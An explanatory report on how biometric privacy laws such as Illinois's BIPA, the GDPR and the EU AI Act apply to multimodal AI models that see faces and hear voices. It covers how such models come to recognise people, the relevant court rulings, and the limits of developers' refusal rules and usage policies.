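# How biometric privacy laws become behaviour rules for general-purpose AI models

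## Biometric data, general-purpose models and the rules that govern their answers

Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the geometry of a face, the sound of a voice or a way of walking, that a computer can use to tell that person from others. Illinois has regulated the collection of such data since 2008, and the European Union and China have since made their own laws. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, accept photographs and often sound as well as text, so people now ask them who someone is, how old they are or where they are from, based on a face or voice. The companies that make the models have written rules for answering these questions, some of which closely follow the wording of a statute while others have no obvious counterpart in law. Distinguishing between them takes some knowledge of how the models process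 faces and what legislators intended.

### Five things a system can do with a face

A phone camera detects faces when it draws a box around each one before taking a picture. Detection establishes only that a face is there. An app that tells a blind user that the woman in a photograph has grey hair and is smiling describes her. Verification checks a claim about identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner or a passport gate compares a traveller with the passport photograph. Identification looks for a name without starting from a claim, as when a photo app finds every picture of an aunt in a family's library. Categorisation puts the person in a group. A checkout camera that estimates whether a customer is over 18 does this, and so would software that guessed the customer's religion.

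The same five are possible with voices. *Biometric recognition*, by the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of an employer that records meetings. The recording alone is not biometric data, even if colleagues can recognise who is speaking. It becomes biometric data once the employer buys software that learns each person's voice and labels the transcript with the speakers' names.

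Ordinary usage of "facial recognition" is much less consistent. The Congressional Research Service, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), found no universally accepted definition of the term. One US government audit office counts detection, analysis and recognition all as facial recognition, while the National Academies, in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), excluded sorting by race, gender or age from their study because experts do not normally consider it face recognition. In 2023, the US standards institute that tests face algorithms split its programme into one track for verification and identification and another for tasks such as age estimation. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also defines identification, verification and categorisation separately.

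The hardest distinction to maintain is between describing a person and categorising them. A model that writes in sentences can move from a description, such as "wearing a headscarf", to a category, such as "Muslim", within a single clause.

### Templates and internal vectors

A dedicated face-recognition system has three parts, which the National Academies call the detector, the feature extractor and the comparator. The detector finds the face, crops it and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels. The extractor, a neural network trained on many pictures of many people, turns the cropped image into a list of numbers called the face template. The comparator computes a similarity score for two templates. No two photographs of a face are identical, so the score never proves a match, and the operator has to choose a threshold above which two templates are treated as the same person. Lowering the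 threshold makes the system miss fewer true matches but wrongly match more strangers.

Verification needs only one comparison, while identification needs a database and works only for people already enrolled in it, meaning that their template or photograph is on file under some label. Larger databases produce more false matches. If a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search through 12 million faces will return about a dozen wrong candidates. The best systems do far better than this on good pictures. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9 per cent of searches in a mugshot database of 12 million people. Accuracy falls sharply when the subject is not cooperating with the photographer.

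The algorithm is now the easy part of building a search engine for faces. Clearview AI, an American company that sells one, says it has collected 30 billion images, most of them from websites. "What set Clearview apart is the database," the journalist Kashmir Hill told the newsletter Understanding AI in *We need to talk about facial recognition*.

A multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text, works differently. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design. A vision encoder *g* turns the image *X* into a set of vectors (lists of numbers), *Z* = *g*(*X*). A further layer *W* converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for words, *H* = *W* · *Z*. The language model then processes the image vectors and the user's question as one sequence and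 writes its answer, without any step that looks a face up in a file.

Such a model can still put a name to a face if the two appeared together in its training data. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* CLIP is an OpenAI image-and-text model trained on captioned web pictures, and many later models reused its encoder. The researchers gave the model several photographs of a person and a long list of possible names, then checked whether it picked the right name for most of the photographs. It could do so for people who appeared only 75 times among 2.8 million captioned images. Training had in effect enrolled these people in a face recognition system, although nobody intended this and no list of them exists.

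Cohen and colleagues traced where in the model the name emerges. They ran an open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on a picture of one subject and partway through replaced the image vectors with those from a picture of a second. When they made the swap in the early or middle layers, the model mostly named the second subject. From about layer 20 on, the swap made no difference because the identity had already passed to the word vectors. Recognition here is spread through the computation, so it is hard to identify any single piece of data as the biometric template.

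It is also less dependable than a dedicated system. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether open models could tell if two photographs showed the same person, a task on which guessing scores 50 per cent. The best model averaged about 81 per cent and a dedicated recogniser about 97. When the pictures were taken thirty years apart, the scores were 66 and 98. The models were small and are now old, and the dataset licences ruled out testing commercial ones, so the results are little evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 perform. But recognition still seems to be the weak point. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) tested four newer models on questions about pictured subjects of all kinds, and 76 per cent of the wrong answers came from mistaking the subject for something or someone else.

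A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks. *FaceLLM* (2025), a multimodal model adapted for faces, was tested on tasks including crowd counting, expression reading, face matching, celebrity naming and the estimation of age, gender and race. It did all of this by answering questions in text, with no separate identification module that a developer could leave out.

One product can also combine the two designs. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026) describes an assistant that remembers the people its user introduces. The multimodal model finds the right face in the picture, a dedicated encoder computes an identity key from it, and the system stores that key in a table. The key is effectively a biometric template, so adding such a memory to a chatbot creates a small face database.

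### Laws about collecting, rules about answering

The Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois General Assembly, 2008) regulates the collection, use, protection, storage and destruction of biometric identifiers and information drawn from them. These steps all fit a biometric template, which a company can collect, keep on a server and delete. The AI Act's definition of biometric identification likewise requires a comparison with the data of people "stored in a database". A model that names a footballer from a photograph has made no such comparison in the ordinary sense, and there is no individual record to delete afterwards. One could argue that the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, amount to a database, but neither law was written with that in mind or settles the question.

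The ICO treats data as biometric at an earlier stage of the process. Under its guidance, which is currently under review, a photograph is not biometric data, but the result of technical processing is if it allows someone to single out the person accurately. It does not matter what the operator intends or how briefly the result exists. On that reading, a multimodal model's internal vectors might be biometric data when the photograph shows a celebrity the model reliably recognises, and might not be when it shows a passer-by the model would confuse with others. That is awkward for a regulator, because the legal status of the same computation would depend on how famous the person is.

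Categorisation doesn't need a database. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* summarises the EU ban on inferring race, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data. Because the ban concerns a conclusion about a person, it is the part of biometric law closest to what a chatbot does when it answers a question.

A developer's rules for its model focus on the model's answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, instructs the model to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if that information is available online. The rule applies whether the model got the information from a face, a caption or a web search. By contrast, a statute about biometric templates can apply in full to a company even if its system never discloses any information to anyone.

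### Where a legal duty can take effect

A company that wants to keep a general-purpose model within such laws can act at seven points, and they control quite different things.

The earliest point at which a developer can act is the choice of training data. Removing names from captions, or faces from pictures, can stop the model from learning to connect them. This is also the point closest to what the Illinois Act addresses, which is the collection of the data. The removal would have to be thorough, because 75 pictures among millions were enough for CLIP to learn such a connection, and it helps only with models trained afterwards. Even a model that has never seen a man's face in training can still compare two photographs of him supplied by a user, or read the name on his badge.

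A usage policy is a contract with customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, forbid using its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, for real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, and for classifying individuals by their biometric data. A policy can cover conduct outside the model's conversations, such as what a customer does with ten thousand harmless-looking descriptions after downloading them. But it does not change the model's answers, and it depends on the company noticing a breach and closing the account. OpenAI says its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements".

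A behaviour specification describes how a model should behave, including what it should refuse, and training has to produce that behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the specification is written mainly for human readers and usually runs up to three months ahead of what the models do. The article adds that training also falls short because it cannot cover every situation, and because a model may learn the right response for the wrong reason and then misapply it. Even so, a trained refusal stays with the model wherever it is used, including in products its developer does not know about.

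A general-purpose model rarely has information about which country the user is in or whether the person pictured has consented, so a refusal designed for the strictest law tends to apply everywhere and block lawful requests as well as unlawful ones. Refusals also come after the image has been processed. OpenAI trained GPT-4V, its 2023 model with image input, to decline to name people, but the encoder still turned each face into vectors before the model generated a refusal. A refusal may be enough to comply with a law that forbids disclosure, but it would be no defence under a law that forbids extracting the geometry of a face without consent if a court found that the encoder does so.

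A system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before a user's conversation, is easier to adjust. A business can write one for its Paris customers and another for its Chicago customers, and change either in an afternoon. A system prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it. In OpenAI's scheme, it can make the model's behaviour stricter, but neither businesses nor users can override the hard rules.

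Filters are separate programs that inspect what goes into the model or what comes out. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes one that scans each uploaded image for text and uses a classifier to score any words it finds, to stop people from submitting forbidden requests as images. A filter that blocked every photograph containing a face would keep the face from reaching the model, which a refusal does not do, but it would also block holiday photos and pictures that blind users want described. An output filter can catch a name but cannot easily determine whether the model took it from the face or from the caption.

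The bluntest measure is to switch a feature off in a region. Only this measure can follow a legal border, as far as the company can tell where its users are, and it requires no judgement from the model. In practice, restrictions sometimes extend beyond one region. Facebook shut down its face-recognition feature altogether in 2021. The following year, Clearview settled a lawsuit under the Illinois Act by agreeing to stop offering its service to individual customers across the United States. Switching off a feature does not affect data the company has already collected or what a model has already learned from them.

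The *Model Spec* is the only one of the seven that covers the law in general terms. It requires the model to operate within applicable law, including local law where a deployment is local. If legal requirements force the model to leave out something the *Model Spec* would otherwise allow, it must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. A refusal to name a face under OpenAI's own privacy rule comes with no such notice, so a user cannot infer from an unexplained refusal that a statute required it.

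### Who owes the duty

Three parties are involved in how a law affects a model's answer: the developer that trained the model, the business that builds on it or uses it, and the person asking. The terms for these parties are easy to confuse because they vary between documents. OpenAI's documents use "developer" for a customer who writes software on top of its models. In the AI Act, a provider is the company that makes a model and puts it on the market, a downstream provider is a firm that builds the model into its own system, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system.

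Suppose a software firm builds a door-entry app on an OpenAI model and a gym installs it. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is the downstream provider and the gym is the deployer. A member who scans her face to enter has no duties under the Act. That evening she asks ChatGPT to name a stranger she photographed in the weights room. She is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity", so OpenAI is the only party left on whom the Act could place a duty. This gives developers a reason to build the rule into the model, where it also applies to people the Act does not cover.

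OpenAI relies more on contract with business customers. Its *Business terms* forbid customers from using the services in breach of applicable law or letting their end users do so. In a help page, *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, the company lists the practices banned by Article 5 of the Act and says it expects individuals, software builders and enterprises to avoid them. Terms like these determine who loses an account or pays whom after a breach, but they do not by themselves release OpenAI from its own statutory duties.

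The Illinois Act, by contrast, applies to any "private entity". The definition, as quoted in the IT Law Wiki's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act*, includes individuals as well as companies and other groups "however organized". Read literally, that covers the gym, the software firm, OpenAI and the curious member. How the Act treats each of them depends on whether they collected or held a scan of somebody's face.

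## Illinois: the Biometric Information Privacy Act and its lawsuits

Illinois legislators wrote the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) with fingerprint readers in mind. The company Pay By Touch had supplied shops across the state with terminals that let customers pay by fingerprint, and its bankruptcy drew attention to the thousands of prints it had stored. The legislature passed the Act in October 2008 without debate, as Ferrero recounts in *Identifiable to Whom?* (2025), and nobody sued under it until 2015. People have filed several thousand suits since 2018.

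The legislature worried mainly that people cannot change a biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint, after it leaks, whereas they can get a new Social Security number.

### Identifiers, exclusions and duties

The Act protects a closed list of biometric identifiers: a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, and a scan of hand or face geometry. It also protects "biometric information", meaning information based on one of these identifiers and used to identify someone. The Illinois General Assembly excluded photographs, demographic data and physical descriptions such as height or hair colour from the definition of a biometric identifier. A company can therefore store portraits without needing consent under the Act. A chatbot's statement that the man in a picture is tall, grey-haired and probably Korean is not a biometric identifier either, so the Act does little to limit inferences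 about sensitive traits. If software scans the geometry of his face, however, the Act covers that scan regardless of what the software infers from it.

Section 15 sets out companies' duties. A company that possesses identifiers must publish a policy for destroying them once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. Before collecting any, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. Since 2024 an electronic signature has been enough, so a well-designed sign-up screen could give the notice and obtain the release from a chatbot's own account holders. The company must also protect the data with the care usual in its industry. It may disclose the data only with the person's consent, to complete a financial transaction the person asked for, or when the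 law requires it. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, even with the person's consent.

The Act does not apply to state and local government, to contractors working for them, or to financial institutions that federal privacy law already covers. On 28 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that a company supplying voice identification to a financial firm was also exempt, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). The Act also excludes data used for health care, but the limits of that exclusion are less clear. Sellers of glasses have invoked it for "virtual try-on" tools that fit frames to a customer's face. Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool* reports that the Seventh Circuit revived a suit over one such tool because the lower court had dismissed it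 before seeing enough evidence.

Companies fear the Act mainly because of section 20, which lets any "aggrieved" person sue. A successful plaintiff may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if they are higher. The court can also award legal fees and issue an injunction.

### From every scan to once per person

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), an amusement park had taken a season-pass holder's fingerprint for entry. The Illinois Supreme Court held that people are "aggrieved", and can sue, when a company handles their data in breach of the Act, even if they show no further harm such as identity theft or financial loss. A missing consent form was now enough for a claim, and a class action could combine the claims of everyone fingerprinted at the gate.

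*Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) increased companies' potential liability further. White Castle required an employee to scan her fingerprint whenever she used its computer system, and the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan gave rise to a new claim. The company estimated that damages for the whole class could exceed $17 billion. The court acknowledged the concern about excessive damages and suggested that the legislature clarify its intent.

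The legislature did so in August 2024. Under the amended section 20, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, for which the person can get "at most, one recovery". The same applies to repeated disclosures to one recipient. The amendment did not mention lawsuits already under way, but on 1 April 2026 the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* that it applies to them too (Chief Judge Brennan, 2026). Reginald Clay, a truck driver, had alleged about 1,500 fingerprint scans at the railroad's facilities. These would have been worth $7.5 million at the higher rate, but he can now get at most $5,000.

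The plaintiffs had argued that turning 1,500 violations into one changes the substance of the law, and Illinois courts do not apply substantive changes retroactively. Brennan replied that the amendment changed only the remedy and left section 15 alone. He read *Cothron* as deciding when claims arise, not how many "violations" count under section 20. He also took "at most" as a sign that judges may award less than the full sum. The federal court was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would decide, and the state court could still reach the opposite result. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) expects that plaintiffs may now put more effort into seeking injunctions. For an AI developer, an order to retrain a model could cost more than the damages.

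### Must the data be able to identify someone?

The most important ruling for AI systems concerns Tag Suggestions, a Facebook feature that proposed names for the people in uploaded photographs. The software turned each face into a string of numbers called a face signature and compared it with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had enabled face recognition. It deleted the signature a fraction of a second after creating it. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends posted pictures of him, so the company computed signatures of his face without asking him.

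In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Nelson (2024), writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Act protects people who have no relationship with the company, however hard they are to reach. The Act covers "a person's or a customer's" data, so the court rejected the trial judge's view that requiring consent from total strangers was unreasonable. This half of the ruling hurts developers that train on scraped pictures, because they can no longer defend themselves by arguing that it is impossible to ask so many people.

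Zellmer still lost, because Nelson reasoned that an identifier must be capable of identifying someone. A face scan that cannot do this falls outside the Act, even though the Act lists face scans. A Facebook product manager had declared that nobody could identify a person from a signature. Zellmer pointed to evidence that a signature could predict age and gender, but knowing someone's gender only narrows the possibilities to about half the population. The gender prediction was also unreliable, since the software had matched Zellmer to a woman.

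The outcome depended more on the evidence in that case than on anything special about the numbers. A face template also identifies people only by comparison. Facebook had no template of Zellmer to compare against because it made templates only for its users. In the earlier *Patel v. Facebook*, the Ninth Circuit had treated making templates from users' uploaded photographs as the central harm the Act addresses. The Act's exclusion of photographs therefore does not exempt a scan merely because software took it from a photograph.

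Ferrero notes that *Zellmer* left open who must be able to identify the person. Lower courts applying the decision have asked whether the company that collected the data could do so by itself. Ferrero argues that it should be enough if anyone could, since companies pass data on to brokers who may be able to add the names. A developer that scrapes faces without names to train AI might owe those people nothing under the lower courts' test, but under Ferrero's it would have to give them notice and a consent form.

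A federal court in Illinois had applied similar reasoning four days before *Zellmer*. The defendant, X, screened images for nudity with PhotoDNA, a program that computes a short code, called a hash, for each image. Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X* reports that the plaintiff lost because he had not alleged that the hashes identified the people pictured. The law firm Benesch reports a second ground, that the complaint contained no specific facts suggesting the program scanned anyone's facial geometry.

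Plaintiffs have done better with claims about voice recordings. In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois woman sued over the audio functions of Facebook and Messenger. Justia's *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc* says she had used them to dictate texts, send voice messages and make calls. Meta replied that it had only ordinary recordings and had never used them to identify her. In June 2026, Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case before trial. She wrote that the test is whether Meta could identify the woman, and Barnes & Thornburg quote her as writing that "BIPA applies if it could." The plaintiff had evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts and match them to people by probability. Illston also rejected the argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment, in which people supply a voice sample under their name. She declined to say at what point a recording becomes a voiceprint.

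Meta sought an immediate appeal, arguing that a technical capability it had never exercised could not make audio recordings "biometric", according to MLex's *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal in US case* (2026). Illston denied the request in July, and MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) quotes her view that *Zellmer* already supplied the legal standard. That standard helped Meta in *Zellmer*, where the plaintiff had no real evidence of a capability to identify. It has hurt Meta in *Delgado*, where the plaintiff has some evidence, although a jury could still find that Meta cannot identify her.

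### Siri and a thirteen-billion-dollar multiplication

To recognise speech, Siri's software turns every utterance into a list of numbers called feature vectors, which the plaintiffs in *Zaluda v. Apple* say can also identify the speaker. On 29 January 2026 a Cook County judge, Michael Mullen, let them sue on behalf of every Illinois resident who had used Siri since September 2014, as Maatman, Ryan and Zmick report in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026). Apple had objected that people use Siri in different ways and that the software had changed, but Mullen found that the relevant process was the same for everyone, so one trial could deal with all their claims. He did not decide whether the vectors are voiceprints.

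McDonald's (2023) argued in another case that its automated voice agent was built to recognise speech, not speakers. Makers of general-purpose models could make a similar argument about their encoders, which produce numbers so that the model can process a picture or a sentence. However, the test Illston applied in *Delgado* gives less weight to the purpose of the numbers than to what someone could do with them.

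The possible damages are very large because consumer products have so many users. According to figures Ferrero cites, the median class has 777 members in suits against employers and 63,450 in suits over digital consumer services. Apple's records showed more than 13 million Apple IDs with an Illinois billing address and a device able to run Siri. At $1,000 each, damages would exceed $13 billion.

| Who is counted | Number | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
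|---|---|---|---|
| Apple IDs linked to Illinois | 13 million | $13 billion | $65 billion |
| Siri users, high estimate | 3.9 million | $3.9 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Siri users, low estimate | 2.6 million | $2.6 billion | $13 billion |

The top row illustrates the high end. It cannot be a count of different residents, because the number of IDs exceeds the population of Illinois, which was about 12.8 million at the 2020 census. Most device owners also never turn Siri on. Apple's former senior director for Siri put the share who do at 20 to 30 per cent, which gives the estimates in the lower rows. Apple may win the case, and a judge who found against it could award less than the statutory sum. For comparison, Facebook settled the Tag Suggestions litigation for $650 million, according to Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a later complaint against the company.

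### Who controls the data

The Gallery app on Samsung's phones finds the faces in a user's pictures, makes a template of each and groups the pictures by person. Users sued because Samsung had never asked for their consent. On 7 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated* (FindLaw). The court held that the relevant verbs in section 15, such as "possess", "collect" and "capture", all require some control over the data. The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that any template left their phones or that Samsung could access it.

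The judges compared the app to a camera lucida, an old drawing aid that uses a prism to project a sitter's likeness onto paper. The artist who traces the face captures it, not the firm that sold the prism. The judges assumed without deciding that the templates were biometric identifiers.

Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026) advises companies to keep biometric data on the user's device where they can, and warns that defendants whose data travel to a server will probably need a different defence. Most people use general-purpose models through a server. A photograph uploaded to ChatGPT goes to computers that OpenAI controls, and the model computes vectors from it there. An open-weight model can be downloaded and run on a user's own laptop, so the photograph and the vectors can stay on that device. Under the Seventh Circuit's reasoning, a developer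 could face a claim when its model processes a photograph on the developer's server, but not when the same model computes identical vectors on the user's laptop.

This defence does not help with training, which developers carry out on machines they control, using data they have gathered or bought themselves.

### Are a model's vectors a "scan of face geometry"?

None of these rulings concerned the internal vectors of a general-purpose model. Suppose an Illinois user uploads a picture of a friend and asks a chatbot to describe it, and the friend sues the developer for scanning her face without a release.

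The developer would probably argue first that an image encoder does not capture "geometry", because it encodes the whole picture and is not designed to measure the distance between someone's eyes. The developer could also cite the suit over PhotoDNA, which failed partly because the plaintiff alleged nothing specific about facial measurements. The friend could answer that dedicated face recognisers also rely on features a neural network has learned, not on distances an engineer has chosen. If "geometry" excluded learned features, most modern face templates would fall outside the Act, and a court is unlikely to want that result.

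She would have more trouble showing that the vectors can identify her. The vectors of a well-known face can lead to a name, as Hintersdorf and colleagues showed in tests on CLIP. If the friend is a private person who never appeared in the training data, her vectors would identify her only if somebody compared them with vectors from another picture of her. The open models that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested were not very reliable at this, though newer ones may well do better. A court that followed *Zellmer* would want evidence about the particular model, and a court that accepted Ferrero's test would also ask what an outsider could do with the vectors.

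The friend's claim is also harder to make because the vectors last only as long as the model needs them to answer, unless the developer keeps them. Nelson expressly left open whether making a face signature and deleting it almost at once counts as collecting it. On present law, her claim looks arguable if she is famous and weak if she is not. It would be much stronger if the product stored her vectors to recognise her next time.

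### The suits against generative AI

The first complaint against OpenAI under the Act, which it invoked in its fifth count, was Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed on 28 June 2023 and known as *P.M. v. OpenAI*. According to Knowing Machines' *P.M. v. OpenAI*, a group of Illinois plaintiffs claimed that the company had taken facial geometry from scraped photographs to train image generators such as DALL-E. Law360's *P.M. et al v. OpenAI LP et al* reports that they dropped the suit less than three months later, so the court never tested their claim.

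Prisma Labs' Lensa app turned selfies supplied by users into "magic avatars". The complaint in *Flora et al v. Prisma Labs Inc* alleges that the company extracted facial geometry from the selfies both to make the avatars and to train its neural networks. The users had agreed to terms that sent disputes to arbitration, and a federal court in California enforced those terms on 8 August 2023, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds That Plaintiffs Must Arbitrate Their BIPA Claims* (2023). This moved the dispute out of open court, where a judge might have ruled on whether the scanning was lawful.

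People who never used the app had no such contract, but they faced other obstacles. Tyrone Brantley sued Prisma, alleging that his pictures were in LAION-5B, a large collection of images used to build the avatar system. A federal judge in Chicago dismissed the case on 6 August 2024. According to Inside Class Actions' *Judge Makes Class Action Claims Against Magic Avatar AI App Disappear* (2024), Brantley had not established standing, meaning an injury that a federal court can address, or shown that the court had jurisdiction over Prisma for his claim. The judge did not decide whether training on a photograph involves scanning the face in it.

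Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* describes a proposed class action in Illinois over Grok, the general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs say Grok collects and stores the biometric data of users who upload pictures of their faces for editing.

The most ambitious cases concern voices. In May 2026 seven Illinois journalists and audiobook narrators, among them the broadcaster Carol Marin, sued a group of companies that Common Dreams lists as Adobe, Google and its parent Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The complaint against Google, Loevy & Loevy's *Marin v. Alphabet Inc* (2026), concerns the models behind Gemini Live, the spoken version of Google's assistant, and NotebookLM, a research tool. In the complaint against Meta, the plaintiffs allege that the company extracted voiceprints from hundreds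 of thousands of hours of speech without asking any of the speakers. They note that Meta negotiated licences with celebrities such as Judi Dench and John Cena, and take this as proof that it knows how to ask for permission. The suits were still pending on 21 August 2026, when The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reported on them.

The plaintiffs' central claim is that the voiceprints are "encoded in the parameters" of the models, not stored in a database that Meta could delete. The complaint says this makes the biometric data and the product the same thing, so the plaintiffs want the court to order Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without the recordings. They also seek separate damages for each of the five subsections of section 15, which would come to $25,000 a person at the higher rate. They cite *Clay* for this, but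 the opinion did not decide whether damages for breaches of different subsections can be added together, and its phrase "one recovery" could support either side.

The plaintiffs will need to prove that their own voices are in the model. They point out in their complaint that Meta's Voicebox model can imitate a speaker from a two-second sample. This is weak evidence of a stored voiceprint, because such a model can also imitate people whose voices were not in its training data. Better evidence would be a model that produced Marin's voice when someone typed her name, or that identified her in an unlabelled clip. Audiobook recordings usually come with the narrator's name attached, so a model trained on them could learn to connect the two.

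### What a refusal changes

The Act requires a developer to obtain consent before it collects a voiceprint or a face scan, to publish a date for destroying it, and not to profit from it. A developer can get consent from its own account holders, but it has no practical way to get a signature from everyone in a user's holiday photographs or every speaker in a training set. Some companies have withdrawn features instead, as Meta did when it switched off certain filters in Illinois and Texas.

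Teaching the model not to name people fulfils none of these duties. The plaintiffs in the generative AI cases have challenged the upload and the training data, and a refusal comes too late to affect either. None of those suits is about a chatbot telling somebody a stranger's name, so Marin's complaint would be just as strong if every model began refusing such requests.

A developer could reply that a model's refusal to name people is evidence that no identification takes place. This argument has some merit. "Biometric information" must be used to identify someone, so a name that a model derived from a face scan might qualify, and giving it to the user might be an unlawful disclosure. A model that withholds the name avoids that particular claim. A consistent policy of refusal could also help persuade a judge that any violation was negligent rather than reckless, which would reduce the damages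 from $5,000 to $1,000.

The refusal is a much weaker defence to the main claim. Meta won *Zellmer* because the evidence showed that it could not identify the plaintiff from a face signature. A company whose model can name people but is trained to decline is closer to Meta's position in *Delgado*, where Illston held that an unused ability can be enough. The refusal might even count against the developer, since a plaintiff could argue that the training would be unnecessary if the model could not identify people. The developer could answer that models also guess, and that a wrong name can do harm. But to rely on *Zellmer*, the developer would probably have to test the model with the refusal training removed and show that it still could not identify people.

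## The GDPR: when a face or voice becomes special-category data

A company's reason for scanning a face matters much more under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, than under the Illinois Act, where liability depends mostly on whether the company scanned a face.

The GDPR covers all personal data, meaning any information about a person who is identified or could be. This includes recognisable photographs and voice recordings. To process either, a company needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not override. Article 9 also bans processing certain more sensitive types of data, known as special-category data, with ten exceptions. A face or voice can become special-category data if somebody uses it to identify a person, or if it reveals something sensitive about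 them, such as their religion.

### When a photograph becomes biometric data

Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* explains that the law defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing, relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Under Recital 51, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a photograph is biometric data only when someone processes it by a specific technical means that allows the person to be identified or authenticated.

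Meeting this definition is not enough to trigger the ban, because *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing biometric data only when it is done "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, a British case about police cameras that scan crowds for wanted people, the judges noted that the drafters had apparently added this phrase to limit how much biometric processing Article 9 would cover.

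A photograph of a wedding guest stored on the photographer's cloud server is ordinary personal data. If a photo app computes a face template from it to find her in other pictures, Article 9 applies because the template is meant to identify her. If a chatbot instead turns the photograph into vectors and reports that she is wearing a green dress, Article 9's rule on biometric data does not apply, because the company computed the vectors to describe her dress. This is true even if the vectors are good enough to pick her out of a crowd, in which case they may well be biometric data under Article 4(14).

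The 2019 guidelines on video devices from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, describe a shop camera that estimates customers' age and gender to choose which advertisement to show them. If the system only sorts people and makes no templates to identify them, the board does not count this as biometric processing under Article 9. The same distinction separates transcribing speech from recognising the speaker.

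In *Delgado*, the Illinois voiceprint case against Meta, Judge Illston asked whether the company could identify the plaintiff. Under Article 9, an unused ability to identify people does not make face or voice data special-category. A trained refusal is therefore more valuable to a developer in Europe than in Illinois. A model's refusal to name people, combined with a usage policy against building face databases, is good evidence that the developer does not process faces to identify anyone.

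A product's terms are not conclusive evidence of its purpose, because regulators also look at what the product does. An assistant that remembers the user's friends by their faces has an identifying purpose, whatever its developer calls it. A company also has to consider everyone whose face it processes, not only the people it hopes to find. The police in *Bridges* argued that they were trying to identify only the people on their watchlist, but the court replied that this required processing every passing face, and that this processing was sensitive too. A chatbot that checked every upload for celebrities would likewise be carrying out sensitive processing of everyone else's face.

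### Traits that somebody can deduce

The second way into Article 9 became much wider with *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) that lawyers usually cite as C-184/20. The case concerned the head of a publicly funded Lithuanian organisation who had not filed a declaration of interest. National law required the authorities to publish such declarations online. As Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains, the published details included the name of the official's partner, from which readers could infer the official's sexual orientation.

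A name is not sensitive in itself, and the wording of Article 9 left unclear whether it covers data that disclose a sensitive trait only indirectly. The article refers to data "revealing" racial origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, but to data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation, which could imply that the second group needs a more direct link to the trait. According to Wiggin, a law firm, the Court rejected that distinction because it would have treated some sensitive data differently from others. Data likely to disclose a trait indirectly therefore get the stricter protection. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* describes this as a very broad reading of the GDPR.

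Later rulings have broadened what counts as special-category data. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court said that the ban on processing such data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that an order from an online pharmacy is health data even though the customer may be buying the medicine for someone else, because a probable link between the customer and the medicine is enough.

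Suppose a user photographs a man on a tram and asks a chatbot what religion he belongs to. The biometric clause does not apply, because the chatbot is not being used to identify him. But if it answers "probably Muslim", it has produced a statement about the religious beliefs of a man others could recognise in the picture. Article 9 covers any personal data that reveal such beliefs, whether the chatbot relied on the man's features or on his prayer cap.

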